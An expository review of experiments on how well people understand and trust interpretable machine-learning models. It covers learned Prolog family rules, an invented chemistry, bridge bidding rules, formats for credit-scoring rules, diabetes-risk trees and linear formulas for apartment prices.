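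The learner starts with background facts, such as who is the father or mother of whom, and with examples of pairs that do or do not have the relation in question. It then searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply every positive example and no negative one. "Grandparent" can come out in two ways:

| Without a helper concept | With the helper concept "parent" |
|---|---|
| X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y. | X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y. |
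| X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the mother of Y. | X is a parent of Y if X is the father of Y. |
| X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z and Z is the father of Y. | X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y. |
| X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z and Z is the mother of Y. | |

The readers in the experiments saw these rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The first rule on the left becomes `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).` The sign `:-` means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and p is the relation that the program defines.

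Without the helper, a relation that spans n generations needs 2ⁿ rules, because each step can go through a father or a mother. The grandparent relation needs four rules, and the great-grandparent relation needs eight. With the helper, three rules are enough however many generations the relation spans.

Some programs can invent a helper like this. Metagol, the learner that Muggleton and colleagues used, fills in templates such as "P holds between X and Y if Q holds between X and Z, and R holds between Z and Y". It can fill one of the blanks with a new relation, but it can only give that relation a label such as p1, so the reader has to work out that p1 means "parent".

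### Familiar names and an unnamed helper

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether familiar names and shorter programs help readers. They analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had passed at least one course in Prolog. Each student read four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Every program used the name p for its relation, so the students had to work out which relation it defined.

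Some students read rules that used "father", "mother" and ordinary people's names. The others saw q1 and q2 in place of the two relations and two-letter codes in place of the names. For each student, two of the four programs included the helper, always labeled p1. The experiment therefore tested a helper without a meaningful name, as a learning program would produce it, rather than one called "parent".

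The students answered seven questions after reading each program. Five asked whether p held between two particular people, and two asked which people would make it true. The students also had to give p a meaningful name, some before the questions and some after. Under the researchers' definition of comprehensibility, readers must answer without seeing the program again. In this experiment the program reappeared beside the first question, so the students had less to remember.

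Muggleton and colleagues report higher scores with familiar names for all four concepts. The advantage was statistically significant only for grandfather, where they estimated it at about one and a half questions out of seven. For great-grandparent, it was about one question and fell just short of significance. Familiar words probably help, but this evidence is fairly weak.

The helper brought no general benefit. The researchers expected it to matter most where it shortened the program most, and they measured length by counting every occurrence of a relation or a variable. The table below gives the length of their programs and the average number of correct answers out of seven for students who named the concept correctly, named it wrongly, or gave no name.

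| Concept | Length without helper | Length with helper | Named correctly | Named wrongly | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

The helper cuts the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its length. Even there, it raised scores only among students who worked with meaningless names and answered the questions before naming the concept, and that result was not quite significant. The helper lengthens the grandfather program. A designer who adds an unnamed concept to shorten a model may therefore gain very little, because the reader has to decode the concept before it saves effort.

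Students who could name a concept scored significantly higher on all four programs, but it is unclear whether naming it helped them answer. Some students in a pilot study at Imperial College London wrote names beside the rules without being asked, which is consistent with naming being helpful. However, students told to name the concept first did no better in general than those who named it afterwards. Muggleton and colleagues accept that students may instead have recognised the concept because they could already work through the program.

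Many students could also apply a program they could not name. The 46 who gave grandfather a wrong name still averaged 5.15 correct answers out of seven. Their wrong names for other concepts were often close, such as "grandfather" for grandparent or "related" for ancestor. Such a reader can predict most of what a model will do but still describe it wrongly to a colleague.

Ancestor was the hardest concept, although its program is much shorter than the eight rules for great-grandparent. It may be hard because one of its rules refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y. A reader has to reapply this rule for each generation and keep track of their place, which a count of symbols doesn't measure. However, ancestor always came last, so fatigue or boredom may explain some of the low scores.

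### Rules for an invented chemistry

Because the students already knew what a grandparent was, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the same relation as chemistry in the second experiment, so that participants would have to learn it. They told 43 other Osnabrück students to imagine a laboratory in which substances called aa, ab and so on take part in two reactions, q1 and q2. The students saw a list of observed reactions and ten test results, five for pairs of substances that were "exothermic" (releasing energy) and five for pairs that were not. The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if any two reactions in a row lead from one substance to the other, just as any two steps of parenthood lead to a grandchild.

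The researchers randomly chose 22 of the students to look for the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote an answer, and only one was correct. The others mostly wrote rules that missed some exothermic pairs or included pairs that were not exothermic. All 22 then answered seven questions like those in the family experiment, studied the four rules that Metagol had learned, and answered seven more.

Excluding the student who had already found the rule, the group's average rose from 1.76 to 5.24 out of 7. Practice on the first set of questions might have helped, so the other 21 students did an unrelated task before they saw the rules. They averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24 and far above 1.76, so most of the improvement seems to come from the rules.

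The starting score of 1.76, though, is lower than guessing would give. A student who guessed every answer would get three right on average (half of the five true-or-false questions and a quarter of the two questions with four possible answers). Many students must therefore have chosen "don't know" or followed a wrong rule. Some of the later gain may have come from students becoming more willing to answer.

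A machine learning system meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion when people who have studied the program it learned are more accurate, on average, than people who have studied the examples. Muggleton and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 75% in the first group and 25% in the second, and they call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

The result is good evidence that people can learn a concept from rules written by a machine, even though "exothermic" was the only meaningful name in the rules. But these readers already knew Prolog, the language the rules were written in. A doctor or a chemist would have to learn the notation first or rely on a translation. Muggleton and colleagues had begun a further experiment with people who had no background in logic or programming, and were translating the problems into ordinary language for them.

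The model was also tiny, with four rules of two conditions each, and the experiment compared it only with raw examples. No group received a black-box model, with or without an explanation. The result supports giving people rules rather than leaving them to study the data, but it cannot show that people learn more from a white-box model than from a well-explained black box.

The test also could not show what experts contribute, because nobody has expertise in an invented chemistry, so no student could have noticed that a rule conflicted with established facts. The rules happened to be correct, and Muggleton and colleagues note that people will benefit only if the machine has learned effectively.

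### Explanations that make people worse

Even correct rules might leave some people worse off. The chemistry experiment was unlikely to reveal this, because students who had only the examples did so badly that their scores could hardly have dropped. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) studied the question using simple games, which people can improve at through practice. A program called MIPlain learned rules for playing, and the researchers turned these rules into written explanations for human players.

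They count an explanation as beneficial if people perform better with it and harmful if people perform worse (C<sub>HM</sub> is below C<sub>H</sub> in the notation above). They draw on cognitive science to describe which properties of a rule set hinder comprehension, and they examine whether there is a "cognitive window", meaning limits on how demanding rules can be for people to benefit from them.

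A correct rule could do harm if it replaces a rough habit that usually works. For example, a player who gives up blocking her opponent's most obvious threat to follow a long rule she only half remembers may play worse than before. An experienced doctor has many more useful habits to lose than a student facing an unfamiliar puzzle, so rules that help beginners won't necessarily help experts.

### Bridge experts rewrite a learned tree

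For *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model*, Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020) worked with bridge players who were experts in the model's subject. Bridge is a card game between two pairs of partners, who first bid for the right to name the trump suit and commit to winning a certain number of rounds. The study concerned one difficult bidding decision. An opponent has made a high opening bid in spades, and your partner has doubled it, which raises the stakes and indicates a strong hand. You can pass and let the opponents play, or bid so that your side plays. Experts have not agreed on an exact rule for this choice.

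Ventos and colleagues generated 1,000 hands for the player who must decide whether to pass. For each hand, they dealt the remaining cards in 1,000 ways consistent with the earlier bids and used a program that calculates the best result when every card is visible. This gave a clear answer for 961 hands, and passing was the better choice in 623 of them. Always passing would therefore be right 65% of the time on these hands.

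They then trained two inductive logic programs on these hands. Tilde produces a decision tree and Aleph a set of rules. These are the average results on hands that the researchers had kept out of training, with about 810 hands to learn from:

| Model | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tilde, broad vocabulary | 89.8% | 22 nodes |
| Aleph, broad vocabulary | 85.6% | 16 rules |
| Tilde, experts' vocabulary | 87.3% | 16 nodes |
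| Aleph, experts' vocabulary | 83.5% | 6 rules |
| Aleph, experts' vocabulary and a more thorough search | 88.2% | 20 rules |

With the broad vocabulary, Tilde's tree was more accurate than Aleph's rules, but the experts said Tilde's trees were generally harder to read. The researchers picked an accurate tree with only 15 nodes for them to study, and even this was somewhat difficult to interpret. Turning each path into a rule did not solve the problem.

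One branch of the tree first checks whether the hand has a suit of at least six cards. If it does, the tree checks whether the hand is worth exactly 4 points, counting 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. The tree recommends a pass at exactly 4 points and a bid at any other total. No sensible player would bid with 3 or 5 points but pass with 4. The computer had probably picked up a coincidence in the sample, and the experts removed the 4-point check.

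They and the researchers rewrote the rest by hand. They translated the tree into ordinary language, removed questions with little support in the data, kept only the paths that led to a bid, merged overlapping ranges, and brought out the number of spades and the way the cards divided among the suits. This left five rules. You bid if you have:

1. no spades;
2. six or more cards in another suit, or at least 16 points;
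3. one spade, suits of 5-4-3-1 or 5-5-2-1 cards, and 6 to 15 points;
4. two spades, suits of 5-5-2-1 cards, and 7 to 15 points; or
5. two spades, suits of 5-4-2-2 cards, and 11 to 15 points.

These rules gave the right answer for 90.6% of the 961 hands, which shows that the experts could remove the strange parts without ruining the model. It does not show that their version beats the 89.8% in the table, because Tilde had learned the original tree from some of the same hands. The soybean experts stated their knowledge from scratch and did worse than the machine. The bridge experts instead corrected a draft, which may be an easier way for experts to use what they know.

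The five rules are shorter than the tree and also differ in form, so either difference could have made them easier to read. Ventos and colleagues relied on the experts' comments and on counts of rules and nodes. They did not test whether other players could apply one version more accurately than the other.

The experts' rewriting also gave the learning programs better concepts to build rules from. When the researchers restricted the programs to the concepts in the five rules, such as the number of spades, Aleph's simplest model shrank from 16 rules to 6 and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. The experts then translated one of the models from the more thorough search. They needed only three of the five rewriting steps, and the result matched their own rules almost one for one.

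## Decision tables, trees and rule lists compared with readers

The bridge study could not separate the effect of a model's form from the effect of its length. Other researchers have compared tables, trees and rules by giving readers questions to answer. Knowing what each form requires of a reader makes their results easier to interpret.

### One loan decision in four forms

Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, took credit rules that a program had extracted from a neural network and displayed them as decision tables. One small table used three inputs: whether the applicant owns property, how long she has been a client, and how much she has saved. Suppose a bank bases its loans on the same three inputs. This invented policy fits in a table with one column for each kind of applicant:

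| Owns property | Yes | Yes | No | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client for more than 3 years | Yes | No | either | either |
| Savings above €5,000 | either | either | Yes | No |
| Decision | Grant | Refuse | Grant | Refuse |

The reader starts in the top row, keeps the columns that fit the applicant, and moves down until only one column is left.

The same policy as a decision tree:

- Does the applicant own property?
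  - If yes, has she been a client for more than 3 years? If yes, grant. If no, refuse.
  - If no, are her savings above €5,000? If yes, grant. If no, refuse.

In an ordered rule list, the first rule that matches decides the case:

1. If the applicant owns property and has been a client for more than 3 years, grant.
2. Otherwise, if she owns property, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if her savings are above €5,000, grant.
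4. Otherwise, refuse.

In an unordered rule set, each rule has to be true by itself:

- If the applicant owns property and has been a client for more than 3 years, grant.
- If she owns property and has been a client for 3 years or less, refuse.
- If she owns no property and her savings are above €5,000, grant.
- If she owns no property and her savings are €5,000 or less, refuse.

All four versions give the same decision for every applicant. For example, a woman who owns her home, opened her account last year and has €20,000 in savings does not get the loan under any of them.

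A reader can easily apply the ordered list to one applicant by stopping at the first match, but understanding a single rule is harder. Rule 2 applies only when rule 1 has failed, so it covers property owners who have been clients for 3 years or less. Someone who read rule 2 alone would think the bank refuses everyone who owns property. Rule 3 applies only when rules 1 and 2 have both failed. Every property owner matches one of those two rules, so only people without property reach rule 3, although it doesn't mention property.

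The ordered list contains four conditions and the unordered set eight. The list is shorter because each rule applies only if the earlier ones did not, so the reader has to infer the remaining conditions. In the tree, the reader can see the earlier answers from their place on the page. With the unordered set, the reader doesn't need to keep track of earlier answers but may have to search the whole set for the rule that fits.

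The policy also has a flaw. The woman with €20,000 would get the loan if she rented her home, so owning property counts against her. A loan officer can spot this in the table by comparing the second column of answers with the third. In the ordered list, the officer would have to realise that rule 2 stops owners from reaching rule 3.

### Tables and trees against rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked inexperienced users questions about credit-scoring models in four formats, including tables, trees and if-then rules. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures: accuracy, response time and users' confidence. Larger models generally made people slower, less accurate and less confident, though this effect was weaker in parts of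 the study.

In *User-oriented assessment of classification model understandability* (2011), Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of learned models and asked which model in each pair was more understandable. The students generally rated trees as more understandable than rules. They preferred larger models for labour agreements, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller models for prescribing contact lenses, which they probably knew less about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that extra steps and inputs can help a reader who already knows the subject. That is encouraging for domain experts, though the study collected only opinions and did not test comprehension.

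Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested what readers could do with a decision tree and a rule list. Both were meant to imitate a random forest, a black-box model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest predicted whether patients had a high risk of diabetes. They extracted the tree from the forest, and another program produced the list. The tree had 31 nodes, counting questions and conclusions, and was much larger than the list.

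The readers were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, who answered five questions about each model. One question asked whether the model would classify otherwise healthy patients above a certain age as high risk. Another asked which group of patients an anti-smoking campaign should target if the model was right. The students did better with the tree despite its size, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

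The order of the rules caused much of the difficulty. To answer one question, the students had to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Readers of the loan list face a smaller version of the same problem, because they have to deduce from rules 1 and 2 that rules 3 and 4 can never apply to an owner.

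Bastani and colleagues note that Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec identified the same difficulty a year earlier in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016). Participants in the 2016 study described when a model would give a particular answer, and they were faster and more accurate with unordered sets of rules than with ordered lists.

If the order of the rules is the main obstacle, an unordered set should compare better with a tree than an ordered list does. In their second comparison, Bastani and colleagues used a 15-node tree and an unordered set to describe the behaviour of a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. They found no significant difference between the two, which fits this explanation, although a test of three questions could easily have missed a modest one.

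Different programs produced the tree and the rules, so the models differed in their conditions as well as their form, and the result cannot be attributed to notation alone. The researchers had also designed the program that extracted the trees, which gave them an interest in the result. The students knew programming, so the if-then-else layout of the rule list should have been more familiar to them than to most doctors.

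### What slows a reader down

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used only unordered rule sets and varied their contents. They recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments, and analysed responses from the 452 who did well enough on practice questions.

The participants read about aliens whose food preferences or medical treatments a machine had supposedly learned. Each screen showed some facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and the participant decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules and the facts. The task is easier than simulation because the reader only has to check an answer. Using aliens kept people from relying on what they knew about food or medicine, so the experiments provide little evidence about the advantage an expert would have.

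Three of the experiments used recipes and three used medicines. In each version, the researchers changed the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts, or how often the same conditions appeared. A new concept was a term that the rules defined before using it. For example, one line defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later line used "windy" as a condition. For comparison, some rule sets left out the definition and put its contents directly into the later line.

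| Change to the rule set | Effect on time, recipes | Effect on time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 seconds | +3.3 seconds |
| One more item in a recommendation | +1.3 seconds (not significant) | +1.7 seconds (not significant) |
| One more new concept | +8.4 seconds | +4.6 seconds |
| Writing the concepts out where they apply, without separate definitions | −15.3 seconds | −11.8 seconds |
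| One more appearance of the same conditions | +2.4 seconds | +2.1 seconds (not significant) |

People were faster when a single long line contained everything than when concepts were defined separately. Narayanan and colleagues had expected separate definitions to save time by keeping the other lines short. The result fits the family-relations experiment, in which an unnamed helper concept brought no general benefit. It is a reason for caution about concepts that a program or designer has made up, but not about established medical terms such as "fever", which doctors already know.

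The changes had much less effect on accuracy. Longer rule sets made people slightly less accurate in the medicine version, while more new concepts made them slightly more accurate. Harder material may have forced people to concentrate. The researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would tend to slow them down.

### Why the rankings disagree

The experiments measured different things. Someone processing a single loan application can work through an ordered list very well, but Bastani and colleagues asked about whole groups of patients, and to answer such questions the reader has to work out what earlier rules have excluded. Readers might have done much better with the list if every question had been about a single case.

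A decision table is convenient for three yes-or-no inputs, but each added input doubles the number of columns in a full table, and ten inputs give 1,024 columns. A tree can skip inputs that make no difference on a particular path. Merging columns, as in the loan table, gives tables some of this advantage, but only if many combinations lead to the same answer. The success of tables in credit scoring therefore doesn't show that they would work for a model with 40 laboratory values. Preferences also vary between subject areas. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and others in which people preferred trees to tables for games.

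Rules are the most sentence-like of these forms, but they never beat a table or a tree in these experiments. Tables beat rules on all three measures in credit scoring, and students rated trees above rules. With the machine learning students, a tree beat an ordered list and came out about even with an unordered set. When different kinds of rules were compared, people did better with unordered sets than with ordered lists. While preparing their experiments, Narayanan and colleagues also tried writing the rule sets as paragraphs, but people seemed to follow the original line-by-line layout more easily. Colouring the conditions blue and the recommendations orange helped readers find the relevant line.

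This evidence counts against the premise that a description is easier to understand the more it resembles the descriptions people already use, at least when "resembles" refers to sentence form. Tables and trees use position on the page to show which conditions belong together, while sentences need words such as "and" and "otherwise". However, the participants were students and online workers, and experts might read rules about their own subject differently. The evidence also compares white-box forms only with each other, so it doesn't show whether experts read rules more easily than a complex black box.

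### Longer rules can be more convincing

A reader who can apply a rule may still not believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured how plausible people considered rules to be, in the study where they found no general preference for shorter ones. The rules were about traffic deaths by country, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers wanted topics that people could understand without being able to tell whether a particular rule was true, so they deliberately did not use expert readers.

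The first experiment used 158 pairs of rules. The two rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases, but one was usually longer. People said which rule they found more plausible and how strongly. The researchers compared length with plausibility using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship. Tau was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, so people tended to prefer the longer rules on those topics. Length made no detectable difference for traffic (0.05) or films (−0.01).

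A long rule might appeal to readers because it gives a fuller picture of what it describes, though it takes longer to check. In one mushroom dataset, a program learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, a rule that covered 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. With another setting, the program produced a rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. That rule covered 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. In 1983, Michalski had already distinguished between identifying a thing and describing it. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to identify an elephant, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like would also want to hear about the size, grey skin, tusks and ears.

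Some of the preference for long rules came from misreading "and". In logic, adding a condition with "and" never makes a rule apply to more cases. But in speech, "he invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not just the people who belonged to both. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a related mistake in 1983. When people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

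Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with extra quiz questions that required people to notice when a rule's conditions could not all be true together. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (tau of −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The word "and" helps make a rule sound like ordinary language, and many people evidently misunderstood it because they read it in its everyday sense.

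Readers also paid little attention to how much evidence a rule had. In one pair, the first rule predicted that English-language films would get bad ratings and was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). The second made the same prediction only for English-language films released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). With only 55 films, a difference of one percentage point means almost nothing. When people saw such figures, their preferences correlated with the percentage (tau = 0.24) but not significantly with the number of films. Printing the counts beside a rule, as AQ21 did for its tumour rules, may therefore not be enough to make readers use them.

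A rule could also seem more plausible because one condition seemed relevant, even if the others did not. In earlier work, Paulheim had found that people trusted rules more when the conditions belonged together. They would accept that a city offers a high quality of life if it is a European capital of culture and has many book publishers, but they were less convinced by a rule that paired being a capital of culture with having many airlines founded there. If several combinations of inputs divide the cases in nearly the same way, a program can choose the one that sounds most coherent without necessarily losing accuracy. For the same reason, a rule's coherence is very weak evidence that it is right.

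### Which rules doctors accept

Medical experts have shown some of the same preferences. Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations from another model, which listed every input as evidence for or against the diagnosis. Ten years later, Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač added "supporting factors" to learned rules. These were other characteristics that differed between patients with and without the disease but weren't needed for the rule. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions, even though the predictions didn't change.

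According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Michael Pazzani and colleagues showed in 2001 that experts more readily accept rules that respect monotonicity, which means that a factor always pushes the conclusion the same way. The loan policy breaks this requirement because owning property helps some applicants and hurts others. Pazzani and colleagues then changed their program to ignore any value that generally went with a conclusion other than the one the rule predicted.

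A program like that produces rules experts will like, but it can also leave their mistakes uncorrected. If doctors approve a rule because it matches what they already believe, their approval adds nothing where the belief is wrong, and the program never shows them the rules that could have corrected it. An unexpected relationship in the data may be a coincidence or a recording error, but it may also be a discovery.

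Bastani and colleagues found an unexpected relationship in their diabetes tree. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree put those with certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, at low risk. A physician said these diagnoses had no known connection with diabetes, but after studying the tree suggested that the patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might have advised them on how to lower their risk. The records were consistent with this, because patients in the same group who had not visited a doctor before had a higher risk of diabetes than those who had visited once, although one would expect people who go to the doctor to be sicker. Using the forest's predictions to decide who should get preventive care could therefore mean withdrawing care from people whose risk is low because they received it.

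The tree was useful here because it contained something a doctor would not have written. If Bastani and colleagues had allowed only medically acceptable conditions, the tree would have looked better, but the forest would still have had the problem. This restriction would do less harm in a white-box model that makes the decisions itself, because removing the nail infection from that model would also remove it from the decisions.

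Experts can also be too quick to explain an odd prediction. The tree predicted that among people under 48 with high cholesterol, the younger ones were at greater risk. High cholesterol may be a more serious sign in a young person, or doctors may do more to protect their older patients. Both explanations sound reasonable, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell which, if either, was correct. The explanation about doctor's visits had better support because they had checked it against the records.

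Agreement with experts is still a useful check. Experts' knowledge comes partly from cases outside the training data, so a rule that fits it has some support from a second source. A program that searches a small sample for patterns will also find many accidental ones, and experts can reject some of these without new data, as the bridge players did with a bid that depended on having exactly 4 points. The check is weaker for conditions the experts know little about, and weaker still if the program has already removed everything they might object to.

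An objection is most useful when it leads to a test. The loan officer who thinks it absurd to refuse a homeowner with €20,000 in savings can check how well similar applicants repaid past loans. But if the bank has always refused such applicants, it has no repayment records of its own for her to check.

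## Apartment-price formulas with two or eight inputs

Bastani and colleagues could not tell how much of their result came from notation, because their tree and their rules also differed in content. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the same predictions and varying only how the model appeared on screen. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before each one, so they could not pick a favorable comparison afterwards.

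The participants were Americans doing paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model trained on sales from 2013 to 2015.

### Working out a price by hand

The smaller of the two models used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

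One apartment in the test had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula gives a price of $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000, or $1,015,000. The apartment sold for $925,000.

The larger model kept these three numbers and added weights for six more inputs: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Its price for the same apartment was $957,560. The screen rounded prices to the nearest $100,000, so it showed $1.0 million for both models. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded prices matched.

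The researchers also invented an apartment to exploit a weakness they could see in the formula. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-input model priced it at $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the formula adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms even though they would leave very little living space.

This apartment has no sale price, so the size of the error is a matter of judgment. The formula overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, predicting $1,190,000 when it sold for $649,000. But it also underpriced a 788-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom, which sold for $1,170,000.

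### What people did with the formula

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups each had a model with two or eight inputs and visible or hidden weights, and the fifth had no model. People in the hidden-weight groups could see which inputs the model used, so it was a black box to them because its weights were hidden, not because it was complex. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

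After practising on ten apartments, each person with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. If someone guessed $1.2 million, saw $1.5 million and settled on $1.3 million, their guess was off by $300,000, which measures simulation, or how well they could predict the model's output. Their final estimate differed from the model's by $200,000, which measures how closely they followed it. Following the model was a good idea on the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, where it was more accurate than people on average, but a bad idea on the two unusual ones.

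Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published test statistics, which together with the group sizes give approximate differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

| Experiment | People | Simulation: visible two-input formula compared with the other versions | Following on ordinary apartments: visible two-input formula compared with hidden eight-input one | Three-bathroom apartment: visible weights compared with hidden ones |
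|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 better | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.2 closer to the model's price |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 1.0 better | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.3 closer to the model's price |
| 3. Own estimates first | 1,000 | not measured | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) |
| 4. Without a warning | 397 | not measured | not tested | 0.4 closer to the model's price |
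| 4. With a warning | 403 | not measured | not tested | 0.0 (not significant) |

The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the American median, in case New York prices had confused people.

Seeing the two-input formula made it much easier for people to predict the model's price. But people who saw all eight weights predicted it worst of the four groups, worse even than people who saw no weights. The two formulas have the same form and use equally familiar words, so the comparison shows fairly cleanly how much size matters. Most people probably didn't work through eight multiplications for every apartment.

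Seeing the short formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although copying its price every time would have improved their estimates on average. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-input version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were no closer to the model's prices. That experiment had only an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

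This comparison also changes both the number of inputs and whether the weights are visible. Tests in the appendix separate the two, and they imply that visible weights made people follow the model slightly less in the first experiment and slightly more in the third, so there is no consistent benefit here either.

People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not. This surprised Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who had expected visible weights to help people notice the mistake. Those with the two-input formula estimated $1.48 million on average when the model's price was $1.5 million, so as a group they barely corrected it.

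The difference between visible and hidden weights was modest, though. The published analysis implies that it was about $37,000 in the first experiment and about $7,000 in the second, where the model's price was $150,000. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, people who saw the weights did not differ significantly from those who didn't in how far they departed from the model's price, but their estimates were further from the actual price.

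### Why visible weights hid the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed that the numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. They thought anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, might also have contributed. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own final estimate. Those with the short formula had correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price. Those with hidden weights had guessed a lower one, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this mistake may have helped them.

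The third experiment provided a clue about this explanation, although it was not designed to test it. The researchers also measured how closely people follow a model by their "weight of advice", which is how far they move from their first estimate towards the model's price, as a fraction of the gap. If you start at $1.0 million, see $1.5 million and move to $1.25 million, it is 0.5. This required people to estimate all twelve prices before seeing any model. Visible weights then no longer affected how people handled the three-bathroom apartment. People may have been more likely to notice the bathrooms because they had first looked at each apartment without a formula beside it.

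In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the step of guessing the model's price so that the guess could not anchor anyone. They used only the two-input model and warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants who could see the model's weights again stayed closer to its inflated price, but this difference disappeared when the warning was given. The pattern was the same for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

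This shows that attention matters and that anchoring on one's own guess about the model cannot be the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for overload, because a warning about the bathrooms would help people who had overlooked them for any reason. Two weights and a constant are also not much information. If overload were the main cause, eight visible weights should impair people's judgment more than two, but in each of the first two experiments the group with the two-input formula stayed closest to the inflated price.

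Another possibility is that the formula made the price look justified. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each account for most of $1.5 million, and someone who follows the sum may mistake checking the arithmetic for checking the price. None of the four experiments tested this. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a related 2021 study by Bansal and others with over 1,500 participants. People were more likely to accept a recommendation when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. The study used explanations of single answers, not models that people could read in full.

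### Predicting a model and catching its errors

Readability therefore helped with only one of the tested abilities that people tend to group under "understanding". The group that best predicted the model's price also corrected it least when it was badly wrong. An experimenter who had measured only these predictions would have concluded that the short visible formula was the best version to give people.

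Reading the formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find its weakness. They point out that they could design the unusual apartments because they saw that the model put a high value on extra bathrooms, which would have been harder to see in a black box. They were looking for apartments the formula would get wrong, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another and had no reason to do so. Catching errors seems to involve at least two activities, inspecting a model before anyone uses it and noticing that a particular answer is wrong. Visible weights may help with the first but hinder the second.

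The researchers suggested that decision aids ask for the user's own estimate first, flag unusual cases automatically, and hide the model's weights until someone asks for them. Hiding the weights this way gives up very little, since an expert who wants to inspect the model still can.

### Would experts have done better?

The participants were lay people, but the claim is about experts. An estate agent might have seen at once that three bathrooms in 726 square feet is absurd, whichever version of the model was on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts could give different results.

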